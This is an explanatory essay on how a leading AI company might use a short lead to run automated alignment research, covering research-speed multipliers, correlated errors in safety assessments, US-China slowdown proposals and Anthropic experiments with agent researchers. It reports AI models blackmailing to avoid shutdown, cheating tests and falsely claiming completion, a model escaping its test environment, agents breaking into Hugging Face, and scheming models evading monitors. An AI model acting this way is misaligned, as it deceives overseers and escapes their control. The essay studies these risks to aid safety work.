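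The factor of three is also the wrong figure for estimating what a lead is worth, because it covers the second phase, when the company is still racing ahead. The pause comes later, when AI is good enough for a handoff. One of the roadmap's authors is 80% confident that AI research would by then be going between 5 and 100 times faster, and the summary's author guesses about 40. With the same exponent of 0.6, safety research would go 2.6 times faster at the low end of that range, 9 times faster at the guess of 40, and 16 times faster at the high end.

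A five-month pause would then yield 13 months of research, nearly four years, or six and a half years. These figures are probably too high, since under the estimate safety falls somewhat further behind past the level of a superhuman coder, but they are no longer obviously small. "Useful but small" fits the run-up to the pause better than the pause itself. Anyone who accepts the larger figures has to explain the roadmap's gloomy outlook by something else, such as the amount of research still needed or the danger of trusting an AI too soon.

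A pause also frees chips and staff from capabilities work. If the safety teams' share of the company's research computing rose from a tenth to a half, their progress would roughly double under Redwood's formula, even with no help from AI. The real gain would probably be smaller if safety research does depend less on computing power, but a company that paused without moving chips to safety research would waste part of its lead.

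### What other plans assume

*Have we already lost* (2026) describes a plan from mid-2024 that relied on AI able to double or triple research productivity. One commenter associates the plan with Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and not with AI safety as a whole. People would first buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to pause if their AI became too dangerous. They would then build this AI, learn to align or control it, and use its work to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

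The plan kept the multiplier low to make the alignment problem easier. Improvised methods would be enough if they worked on AI that was useful enough to double or triple the pace of research. The last step of the plan got the least thought, and many people hoped they could "wing it". People preferred to buy time through promises and regulation, and winning the race by many months and spending that lead was "a distant, dispreferred alternative". Since then, many of the governance efforts have failed, and the post's author now thinks it more likely that Anthropic will gain and keep a lead. Spending a lead, which few people wanted to rely on in 2024, may now be one of the main options left.

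*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) sets out a plan for an imaginary responsible developer, Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier but not necessarily ahead. As in the roadmap, Magma would advance quickly at first. Clymer thinks that until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, the systems are not very dangerous and slowing down would gain little. He expects a threefold speed-up in software research to multiply the overall pace of AI progress by only about 1.5. He thinks Magma should probably slow down at some point after that, but finds it hard to say when.

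*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* also gives a more hopeful example, in which eight months of research at ten times the normal speed produce 80 months of progress, or more than six years. Clymer does not argue that the multiplier will be ten. He uses the example to show why safety researchers should spend their time now preparing to use AI, since raising the multiplier from 10 to 11 would gain them eight months of research. At a multiplier of 3, the same 10% improvement would gain less than two and a half months, so the smaller the expected speed-up, the less sense it makes to put off ordinary alignment research until AI can help.

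In *What's the short timeline plan*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asks what he would tell a company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 but would accept a delay of no more than three months. He imagines the company using that AI to "compress 100 years of human AI safety research into less than a year". That takes a multiplier of more than 100, and at that rate even a three-month delay would yield over 25 years of research. He does not defend the figure, which describes what he regards as a minimally stable outcome. He compares his plan to making sure that a car at least has brakes, and most of it is about reaching that outcome without a disaster, using roughly the methods that already exist.

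Bowman is the least specific. In *The Checklist* he pictures AI "very significantly speeding up progress" on both capabilities and safety. His later plan, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, depends on automated alignment researchers but mentions neither a lead nor a multiplier. Under this plan, a company would check each new model for misalignment in many different ways, look for the cause of anything it found, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. The number of rounds that fit into the lead would then matter most. If a round took two weeks, a three-month lead would allow about six.

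Faster analysis would shorten each round, but retraining would take just as long as before. Extra rounds also carry a risk, because each one favours models that pass the checks, including any that are misaligned in ways the checks miss. Bowman thinks a company with many good and varied checks might go through thousands of rounds without much harm, but with only two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be enough to let a dangerous model through. He also accepts that aligning a human-level system could be enormously slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave the company enough time.

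The multipliers in published plans range from two to more than a hundred, and most of the plans assume a figure without arguing for it. Each research time below is the length of the lead times the multiplier, except Finnveden's, which counts labour.

| Plan | Date | Lead | Multiplier for safety research | Research time implied | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | 2023 | None given; a four-year programme | 100 to 1,000, if AI does 99% to 99.9% of tasks | No figure for a lead | Argued from the share of tasks; the share is a hope |
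| Finnveden | 2023 | Counted per month | Labour of 15,000 researchers at 15 times human speed | 18,750 researcher-years per month of lead | Calculated from a guessed exchange rate between tokens and research |
| The 2024 plan in *Have we already lost* | 2024 | "Many months", as a fallback | 2 to 3 | 12 to 18 months from a six-month lead | Assumed |
| Hobbhahn | 2025 | Delay of at most 3 months | Over 100 | Over 25 years | Assumed |
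| Clymer | 2025 | None given; 8 months of AI help | 10 | 80 months | Assumed, as an example |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | April 2025 | 2 months over DeepCent; other rivals start 3 to 9 months behind | 20 with Safer-1 | 40 months | Argued for AI software research, assumed for alignment |
| Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers* | 2025 | None | None | None | No figure to argue for |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | October 2025 | 2 to 9 months | 3, taken from the later roadmap | 6 to 27 months | As for the roadmap |
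| *AI 2040* alignment roadmap | July 2026 | 1 to 12 months, with some kept back | About 3 before the pause; 2.6 to 16 during it if the 0.6 exponent holds | 13 to 79 months from a five-month pause | Direction argued, exponent assumed |

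## The case that faster research could mislead the people relying on it

Some researchers doubt that more alignment research always brings a developer closer to a safe system, although all of these plans measure research in months or years as if it did. They think a company could do several years' worth of research during a short lead and gather a large, convincing body of evidence that its next system was safe when it was not.

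Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They worry that a developer could fail to align its next system but believe it has succeeded. They set aside the danger that a misaligned AI researcher might sabotage its work on purpose, because they think agents with no hidden aims could mislead people too. They also set aside the possibility that people and agents find no way to align the next system and the developer knows it, since the developer could then stop.

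### What the research has to produce

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each agent, like Leike's alignment MVP, helps to align a more capable successor. Before the developer puts that successor to work, the people in charge need an estimate of how likely it is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this the overall safety assessment. It may be a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), a risk report or one researcher's judgement.

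A good assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that if developers put the risk at 1% a hundred times, they are wrong about once. If the next agent will also do alignment research, the assessment has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research, so a mistake about one agent can make the assessments of its successors unreliable. For a company that is using up its lead, the assessment just before the handoff matters most, because people may no longer be able to correct it afterwards.

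Researchers cannot directly measure whether a very capable agent is aligned without putting it somewhere it could cause serious harm and watching what it does. Instead, they use proxies, such as testing whether a model lies under pressure, looking for signs of deception in its internal activity, or trying out their methods on weaker models made misaligned on purpose. Someone then has to decide what the results imply about a different, more capable system in situations nobody has tried.

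That decision is a fuzzy task, and people are bad at it. Some fuzzy tasks cause little trouble. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably, so developers can train an AI on their answers. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong and an AI trained on it learns the same mistakes. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted without good evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

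Tasks that look clear-cut can also require fuzzy judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the results. Whoever writes the safety assessment relies on all these choices, perhaps without knowing that the agent made them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

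Even if every paper is sound, people can misjudge the combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together they look very reassuring, but all ten may assume the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail together, and the risk is much higher than it seemed.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that its next agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports one test, and a safe agent always passes. If the method behind the test works, a scheming agent passes half the time. But there is a 10% chance that the method does not work, and then a scheming agent always passes. Its chance of passing any one test is therefore:

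0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55

Now suppose the agent passes all ten tests. If the papers use ten unrelated methods, a scheming agent had a 0.25% chance of passing them all (0.55 multiplied by itself ten times), and the developer can put the risk of scheming at about 0.25%. If all ten papers use the same method, there is a 10% chance that they are all worthless, which raises a scheming agent's chance of passing all ten tests to 10.1% and the risk of scheming to 9.2%, about 36 times higher.

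| Papers, all reassuring | Risk of scheming if the methods are unrelated | Risk of scheming if all share one method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

If its agents worked ten times as fast, the developer would have a hundred papers instead of ten. Anyone who treated those papers as independent would conclude that the danger was gone, even though the extra ninety had lowered the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Testing the method would help much more. If testing could reduce the chance that the method doesn't work from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would bring the risk down to about 1.1%.

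In practice it is hard to tell which papers depend on one another. Copies of one agent share their training and so their blind spots. Human reviewers also share biases, and a whole field can share an unwritten assumption. A group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, if someone tosses two coins and notes whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. Many papers may rely on the assumption that a model cannot deliberately influence its own training, and if the next model learns to do so, they all fail at once.

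A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but then people would be trusting the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues hope that methods from forecasting and safety engineering will help. Safety engineers, for instance, have proposed networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another, though these can include only the links someone has thought of.

### Why the errors would be harder to spot

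Human research has these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from AI.

Faster research could mislead the people relying on it mainly because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are the hardest to find. More training may make them even harder to find.

Agents also make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. A reviewer may not think to look for this because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Models can also sometimes identify the author of a text from very slight clues, so they may recognise a test from signs that no human reviewer would check.

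Agents' errors are also more likely to coincide. A hundred copies of the same agent may all miss a mistake that one of a hundred researchers with different training might catch. The volume of research makes checking harder, because a larger body of papers can contain more hidden links, and reviewers with a lot to read may rush checks that take hours to do carefully.

A method for aligning a superintelligence may depend on concepts people do not have, or on patterns an AI has learned from more data than anyone could read. In that case, people might not be able to follow the argument for the method well enough to find an error in it.

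These problems get worse once agents choose their own measures of success. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people designed the score and the agents tried to raise it. If an agent designs a flawed score and nobody notices, all later research that tries to raise that score will inherit the flaw.

Much of this argument is reasoning about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI research compared with human research. They do cite evidence that current models misreport their work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. Both models date from the spring of 2026. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures do not establish that misleading work gets past reviewers.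 To test whether it does, they suggest that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help.

### Why trial and error may not help

Scientists have often been wrong for decades and still made progress, because later experiments exposed their mistakes. This kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after they have started using a misaligned system. Carlsmith similarly argues that a developer can try again if a flaw in capabilities research ruins a training run, but may not be able to after a flaw in a safety case.

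Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to be reliable at these judgements from the start, and that human approval is too poor a guide for training them. One alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. An agent trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent learns nothing useful about honesty from them. And if people cannot judge the new tests, they cannot tell whether the training worked.

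The other alternative is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers until a person has to judge only the step on which the answer depends. This suits an argument like a proof, where the conclusion follows if every step is right. But a safety assessment rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another, and no existing method combines them well. Some pieces also remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent.

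### Passing the test without becoming safer

Anthropic's experience shows that a good score can mislead. In fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour in the test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

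Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, though anyone who looked only at those dilemmas would have thought the problem almost solved. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Anthropic had used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way.

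Other training carried over better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude faces no temptation in these conversations, but training on them lowered misbehaviour in the test as much as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did best in the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

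So researchers can find alignment training that carries over to new situations, and they can tell it apart from training that doesn't if they keep some tests separate. Chen and colleagues likewise found that their agents' methods worked on a held-out benchmark, except when the agents had optimised for only one benchmark. The separate tests can expose a bad fix, but they are proxies too, and passing them doesn't prove that a fix will hold in a much more capable system.

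The problem remained seven months later. Writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

One of the main proxies, a model's written reasoning, is also getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team is therefore putting more effort into tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If those tools do not improve fast enough, a company could enter a pause with AI researchers that work much faster but whose thinking is harder to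 monitor.

### How much of alignment is ordinary science

In 2025, Carlsmith had already given reasons for more optimism. He groups research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number has gone up. In sciences such as biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data, which they have generally done well. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and they often still disagree. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but he would not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

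Much alignment research is empirical in this sense. For example, researchers have trained models on insecure code and found that the models began to misbehave in other ways. They can repeat such experiments quickly, change the model and look inside it. They have far better access to the model than neuroscientists have to the brain. Carlsmith therefore expects people to judge this work about as well as they judge other experimental science, and to be able to automate it.

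He is less confident about the conceptual part of alignment, which includes overall strategy and safety cases. But he thinks automated experiments could help there by showing which methods of checking conceptual work are reliable. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could even have an AI predict what would happen in a simulation of a small civilisation, then run the simulation to check the prediction.

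People can also judge research by how it came about. Someone who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of the authors' reputation and the reviewers who read it. Likewise, researchers who understood their agents' behaviour and goals could put some trust in work they cannot fully check. Carlsmith thinks researchers could learn a great deal from studying behaviour even if they could see little of the agents' thinking, provided the agents were not scheming. But scheming is harder to rule out if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey reports.

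One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it underrated the conceptual side of ordinary science. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found conflicting figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the measurements would not have resolved the conflict, because one of them rested on an unstated false assumption. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests such an explanation, others can probably test it. The commenter was more worried about an AI that suggests nothing. People can check a flaw that an AI points out more easily than its assurance that a paper has no flaws, and a safety assessment contains many such assurances.

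Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher can be built without major conceptual advances that experiments cannot test. But he says that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think people could make disastrous mistakes at that step.

### Who makes the final judgement

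Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, commented on the essay that capabilities researchers can always fall back on objective measures, such as how much money AI earns or, later, how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. Alignment has no such measure, so however many layers of automated checking a company adds, the final check is a human judgement that may be wrong. Dai thinks this may make alignment research inherently harder to automate. Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, and that this was one reason to hold back capabilities as well.

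Carlsmith's argument holds best for separate experiments, especially those in which researchers can hold back a test, as Kutasov and colleagues did. Agents could run a large number of such experiments during a lead and discard many methods that do not work. Dai's point, like that of Bowkis and colleagues, applies most to the decision at the end of the pause, when people must judge what the combined results imply about a system more capable than any they have tested.

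A company could prepare for that decision by having its agents test the assumptions their papers share, and by using different models and methods where it can. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would then try to predict the original findings from the new studies alone, which would show how much of the research those studies had captured. People would have fewer studies to check and fewer hidden links between them to worry about, but they would still have to trust that the new studies left out nothing important.

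The harm from a misleading assessment also depends on what the company would have done without it. Under the *AI 2040* roadmap, the company's leaders lean towards continuing even at considerable risk. False reassurance might then change little, and any sound findings would still be useful. It would do more harm at a company prepared to stop, because a hundred papers with the same hidden flaw could persuade that company to continue.

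## The case for using a lead to gain more time

Some people doubt that any company could finish the necessary alignment research in a few months, however fast its AI agents worked. They would still use AI during a lead, but partly to help rivals and governments agree to slow down together, so that alignment research could continue for much longer than one company could manage alone. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have developed this view in the most detail.

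### Why three months would not be enough

Kokotajlo thinks people could probably solve alignment with enough time, but in July 2026 he said a few months would probably be too little. One reason is that a scheming model could hide the worst failures from a company's tests until it was too late to fix them.

He also expects interruptions to add up. Several new kinds of AI may come between today's systems and superintelligence, each with many training runs, and a company may have to stop and start again with a different design more than once. Precautions also take time. For example, if a safer training method needs more computing power, the run takes longer on the same chips.

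Kokotajlo adds that most things take more than three months, so a deep unsolved problem surely will. This argument is weak because automated research is supposed to change how much people can do in three months. His other reasons apply even with a large multiplier, since running agents faster does not shorten a training run or expose a deceptive model.

He suspects that human researchers without AI help would fail even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, would succeed. However, those AIs would already have to be aligned and honest, and a company would first have to develop them.

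### What *AI 2040* proposes

The AI Futures Project presents the plan in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without it.

The two governments do not have to trust each other. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the governments could license every new chip and send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a small city. The project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the chips. They would move these chips to data centres that the other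 side could audit, with equipment that shows what the chips are doing.

AI companies would also have to publish their research methods, and competitors in several countries would be free to catch up, so the leader would deliberately give up its lead. Each country would put its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Without this safeguard, both sides would have far more chips after the slowdown than before it, and a renewed race would go even faster.

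Automated researchers would start work in the mid-2030s, when both countries pause AI development at systems about as capable as the best human experts. These systems might still be misaligned, so they would work in closed data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. They would do research to make themselves more trustworthy before a much larger number of them began work on aligning superintelligence. If they failed, the pause could continue.

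A company could attempt the same research during a private lead, but under worse conditions. Monitors trained by different companies are less likely to share blind spots, and outside scientists could check published methods. Without a race, developers would also have less reason to give up models whose reasoning people can read. All this would help with the overlapping errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, though a false assumption shared by the whole field could still go undetected.

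The agreement would not last forever either. Alexander points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government could train a dangerous AI on hidden chips, and better algorithms might eventually let much smaller groups do the same. A member of the *AI 2040* team estimates about a 50% chance that the agreement collapses or seriously weakens before 2040, but only about a 10% chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts unnoticed in that time. The speed of alignment research still matters because even a shared delay can run out.

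### How AI could help win time

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith argues more generally for this use of AI. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI improves AI, which speeds up the next round of improvement. In the other, AI makes people better at handling dangerous systems, so they can safely use more capable AI and get still more help. The second loop can keep up with the first by producing safety research faster, or slow it down by helping people recognise danger and restrain development.

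AI could, for example, help build the tools for verifying an agreement. Carlsmith mentions monitoring devices on chips and inspection methods that do not expose a company's secrets. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for *AI 2040* would take one to two years to develop. If AI made all of that work five times faster, it would take about two and a half to five months, which might fit within a lead. Governments would still have to install the equipment and satisfy themselves that the other side had not tampered with it. People would also have to decide whether an odd reading meant a secret project or an accounting mistake.

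A company could also have its agents look for convincing evidence of danger. This is easier than proving that a system is safe, because one clear and repeatable failure can establish a danger, while a safety assessment has to rule out failures nobody has thought of. People outside the company could repeat the experiment that revealed the failure. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argues that open research would also let people learn which practices are frightening and stop using them.

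Events in 2026 suggest that such evidence can change minds. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development, as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. The break-in was probably only one of several causes, since Anthropic had already called in June for a way to coordinate a pause. A laboratory demonstration may also impress people less than a real attack on companies.

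Agents could also reduce the money, time or capability that a company gives up to use a safety method, which would make rivals more likely to adopt it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations about ethical dilemmas, a method that might spread because it worked with a small amount of data. If rivals adopted enough such methods, it would matter less who was ahead, and a leader could wait longer. But methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, and a company that adopts them may feel safe enough to speed up.

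All this takes labour away from alignment research, so a company has to decide whether the exchange is worth it. Suppose it has a four-month lead and agents that make research five times faster. If they all do alignment research, it gets 20 months' worth. If it diverts a quarter of that effort to winning time, it loses five months' worth. A shared delay of one more year, to take an arbitrary figure, would bring 60 months' worth at the same speed. The effort pays off if it raises the chance of such a delay by more than:

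5 ÷ 60 ≈ 8%

The multiplier doesn't affect this choice, because it applies equally to the research lost and the research gained. Giving up one month of research for a chance at twelve more breaks even when that chance is about 8%, whether the multiplier is 3 or 100. So people who disagree about how much AI speeds up research need not disagree about this choice. They need to know how much one company's efforts could change the chance of an agreement, and nobody has a good estimate of that. *AI 2040* puts the chance that anything like its plan happens at 5% to 20%, but that is the total chance, and a single company might raise it only slightly.

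### When to start

Like the alignment roadmap for a single company, Carlsmith gives a reason to save a pause until AI is very useful. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet overpower humanity, given the precautions around them.

He is unsure that such a sweet spot exists. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or developers might pass through the safe range too quickly to benefit. He also doubts that using restraint early leaves less of it for later. Early attempts to slow down could give companies and governments practice at cooperating and make later attempts easier. Others also have good reason to distrust a company that races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

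Carlsmith also notes that AI may become useful for coordination before it is good enough to do alignment research. A company could then start work on verification tools well before a pause, rather than fitting everything into the last few months of its lead. Once the pause begins, its safety researchers no longer get more capable AI assistants.

### If the agreement fails or never comes

Many people think the United States and China will not agree to slow AI development. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *AI 2040* argues that China is behind and also worried about losing control, so an enforced tie would suit China. Critics of the plan respond that China may refuse any deal that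 keeps it behind, while the United States may insist on staying ahead.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese companies build largely on American progress. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, he defends recommending what would be good even if the people he is addressing probably won't listen. That is a fair defence of publishing a plan, but a company deciding how to use a three-month lead needs a plan that is more likely to be adopted.

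An agreement could also fail after both sides had signed it. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project about its plan, one critic argued that controls on large data centres would not be enough, because if researchers kept publishing, somebody might find an algorithm that could produce a superintelligence on modest hardware. The critic wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research, whereas *AI 2040* proposes openness. The project replied that its plan is meant to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. It also regards a complete shutdown of AI development as a serious alternative that might even be better. Another critic doubts that anyone could control millions of AI systems as capable as the best human experts, with or without an agreement.

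The other main objection is that a leader that stopped to wait for an agreement might lose first place to a less careful competitor. The people who signed the July petition accepted that slowing down alone was too risky for any company. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example of how quickly a competitor can step in. After a dispute with Anthropic over safety, the US Defense Department cut back its use of Claude, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks.

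A company can partly get around this by making its promise conditional. Lawfare reports that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. Nobody has to stop first under such a promise, but the promise has no effect until verification works, which is another reason to have AI help build the verification tools. A leader that stops without such an arrangement has to hope that others join before its lead runs out. If they don't, it is left with only the research it did in the meantime.

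### Whether companies would hold back

Many people inside the leading companies want them to be more cautious. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates. They said Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety.

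OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Its first point matters here because a company that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one gives up sales without using up any of its lead, and may even extend it.

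Both companies have also held back training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at the time it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. By the end of November, Anthropic had decided to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

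*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be half of it. The company probably gave up less of its lead than that, since delaying one training run does not stop all other capabilities research. But it also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), and Amodei asked Congress for rules on AI. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

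Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety improved. They wanted common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, but did not explain who would enforce them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), adds that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September and said that the pause had hurt it competitively.

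These delays are better evidence than essays and petitions because the companies gave something up. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to oppose what they support in public, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. But Anthropic chose how long its delay would last, and used it mainly to improve alignment and protect its models from theft. Waiting for an agreement would be harder, because the company would have to hold back without knowing when, or whether, its rivals would join.

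## What automated alignment researchers have achieved in experiments

A company gains little by holding back unless its AI agents can do alignment research. The most direct evidence that they can comes from two Anthropic studies, published in April and August 2026. In both, teams of Claude agents worked on alignment problems for days with almost no human help and scored higher than human researchers.

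### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April, Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem people will face if they have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels a set of examples, often wrongly. A stronger model is then trained on those labels. It can learn to reproduce the weak model's mistakes, so researchers look for training methods that get it to use its existing capabilities and outperform the weak model.

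The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If a student trained only on the teacher's labels reaches 65%, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

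Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. The copies worked 800 hours in total, which cost about $18,000. They could read one another's findings on a shared forum and submit answers as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR, but they never saw the correct labels.

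Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples about which the teacher was most confident, then on the rest, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept only the examples whose labels fitted patterns the strong model already recognised in the data, and reached 0.75. The agents succeeded in many directions the authors had expected to fail. People could still understand the methods, and checking them took the authors far less time than inventing them would have.

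The agents did much better when each began from a different direction, even a vague one. For example, one might start with tools for looking inside the model and another with changing how much weight each example got. Without these hints, they soon settled on similar ideas but still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

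Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new kinds of data, adjusting only the settings. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code, where its score was about double that of the human-tuned methods. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

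The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system for its commercial models. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. According to the technical account, this method had reached 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting the large model's own judgements was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

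### Ten alignment failures

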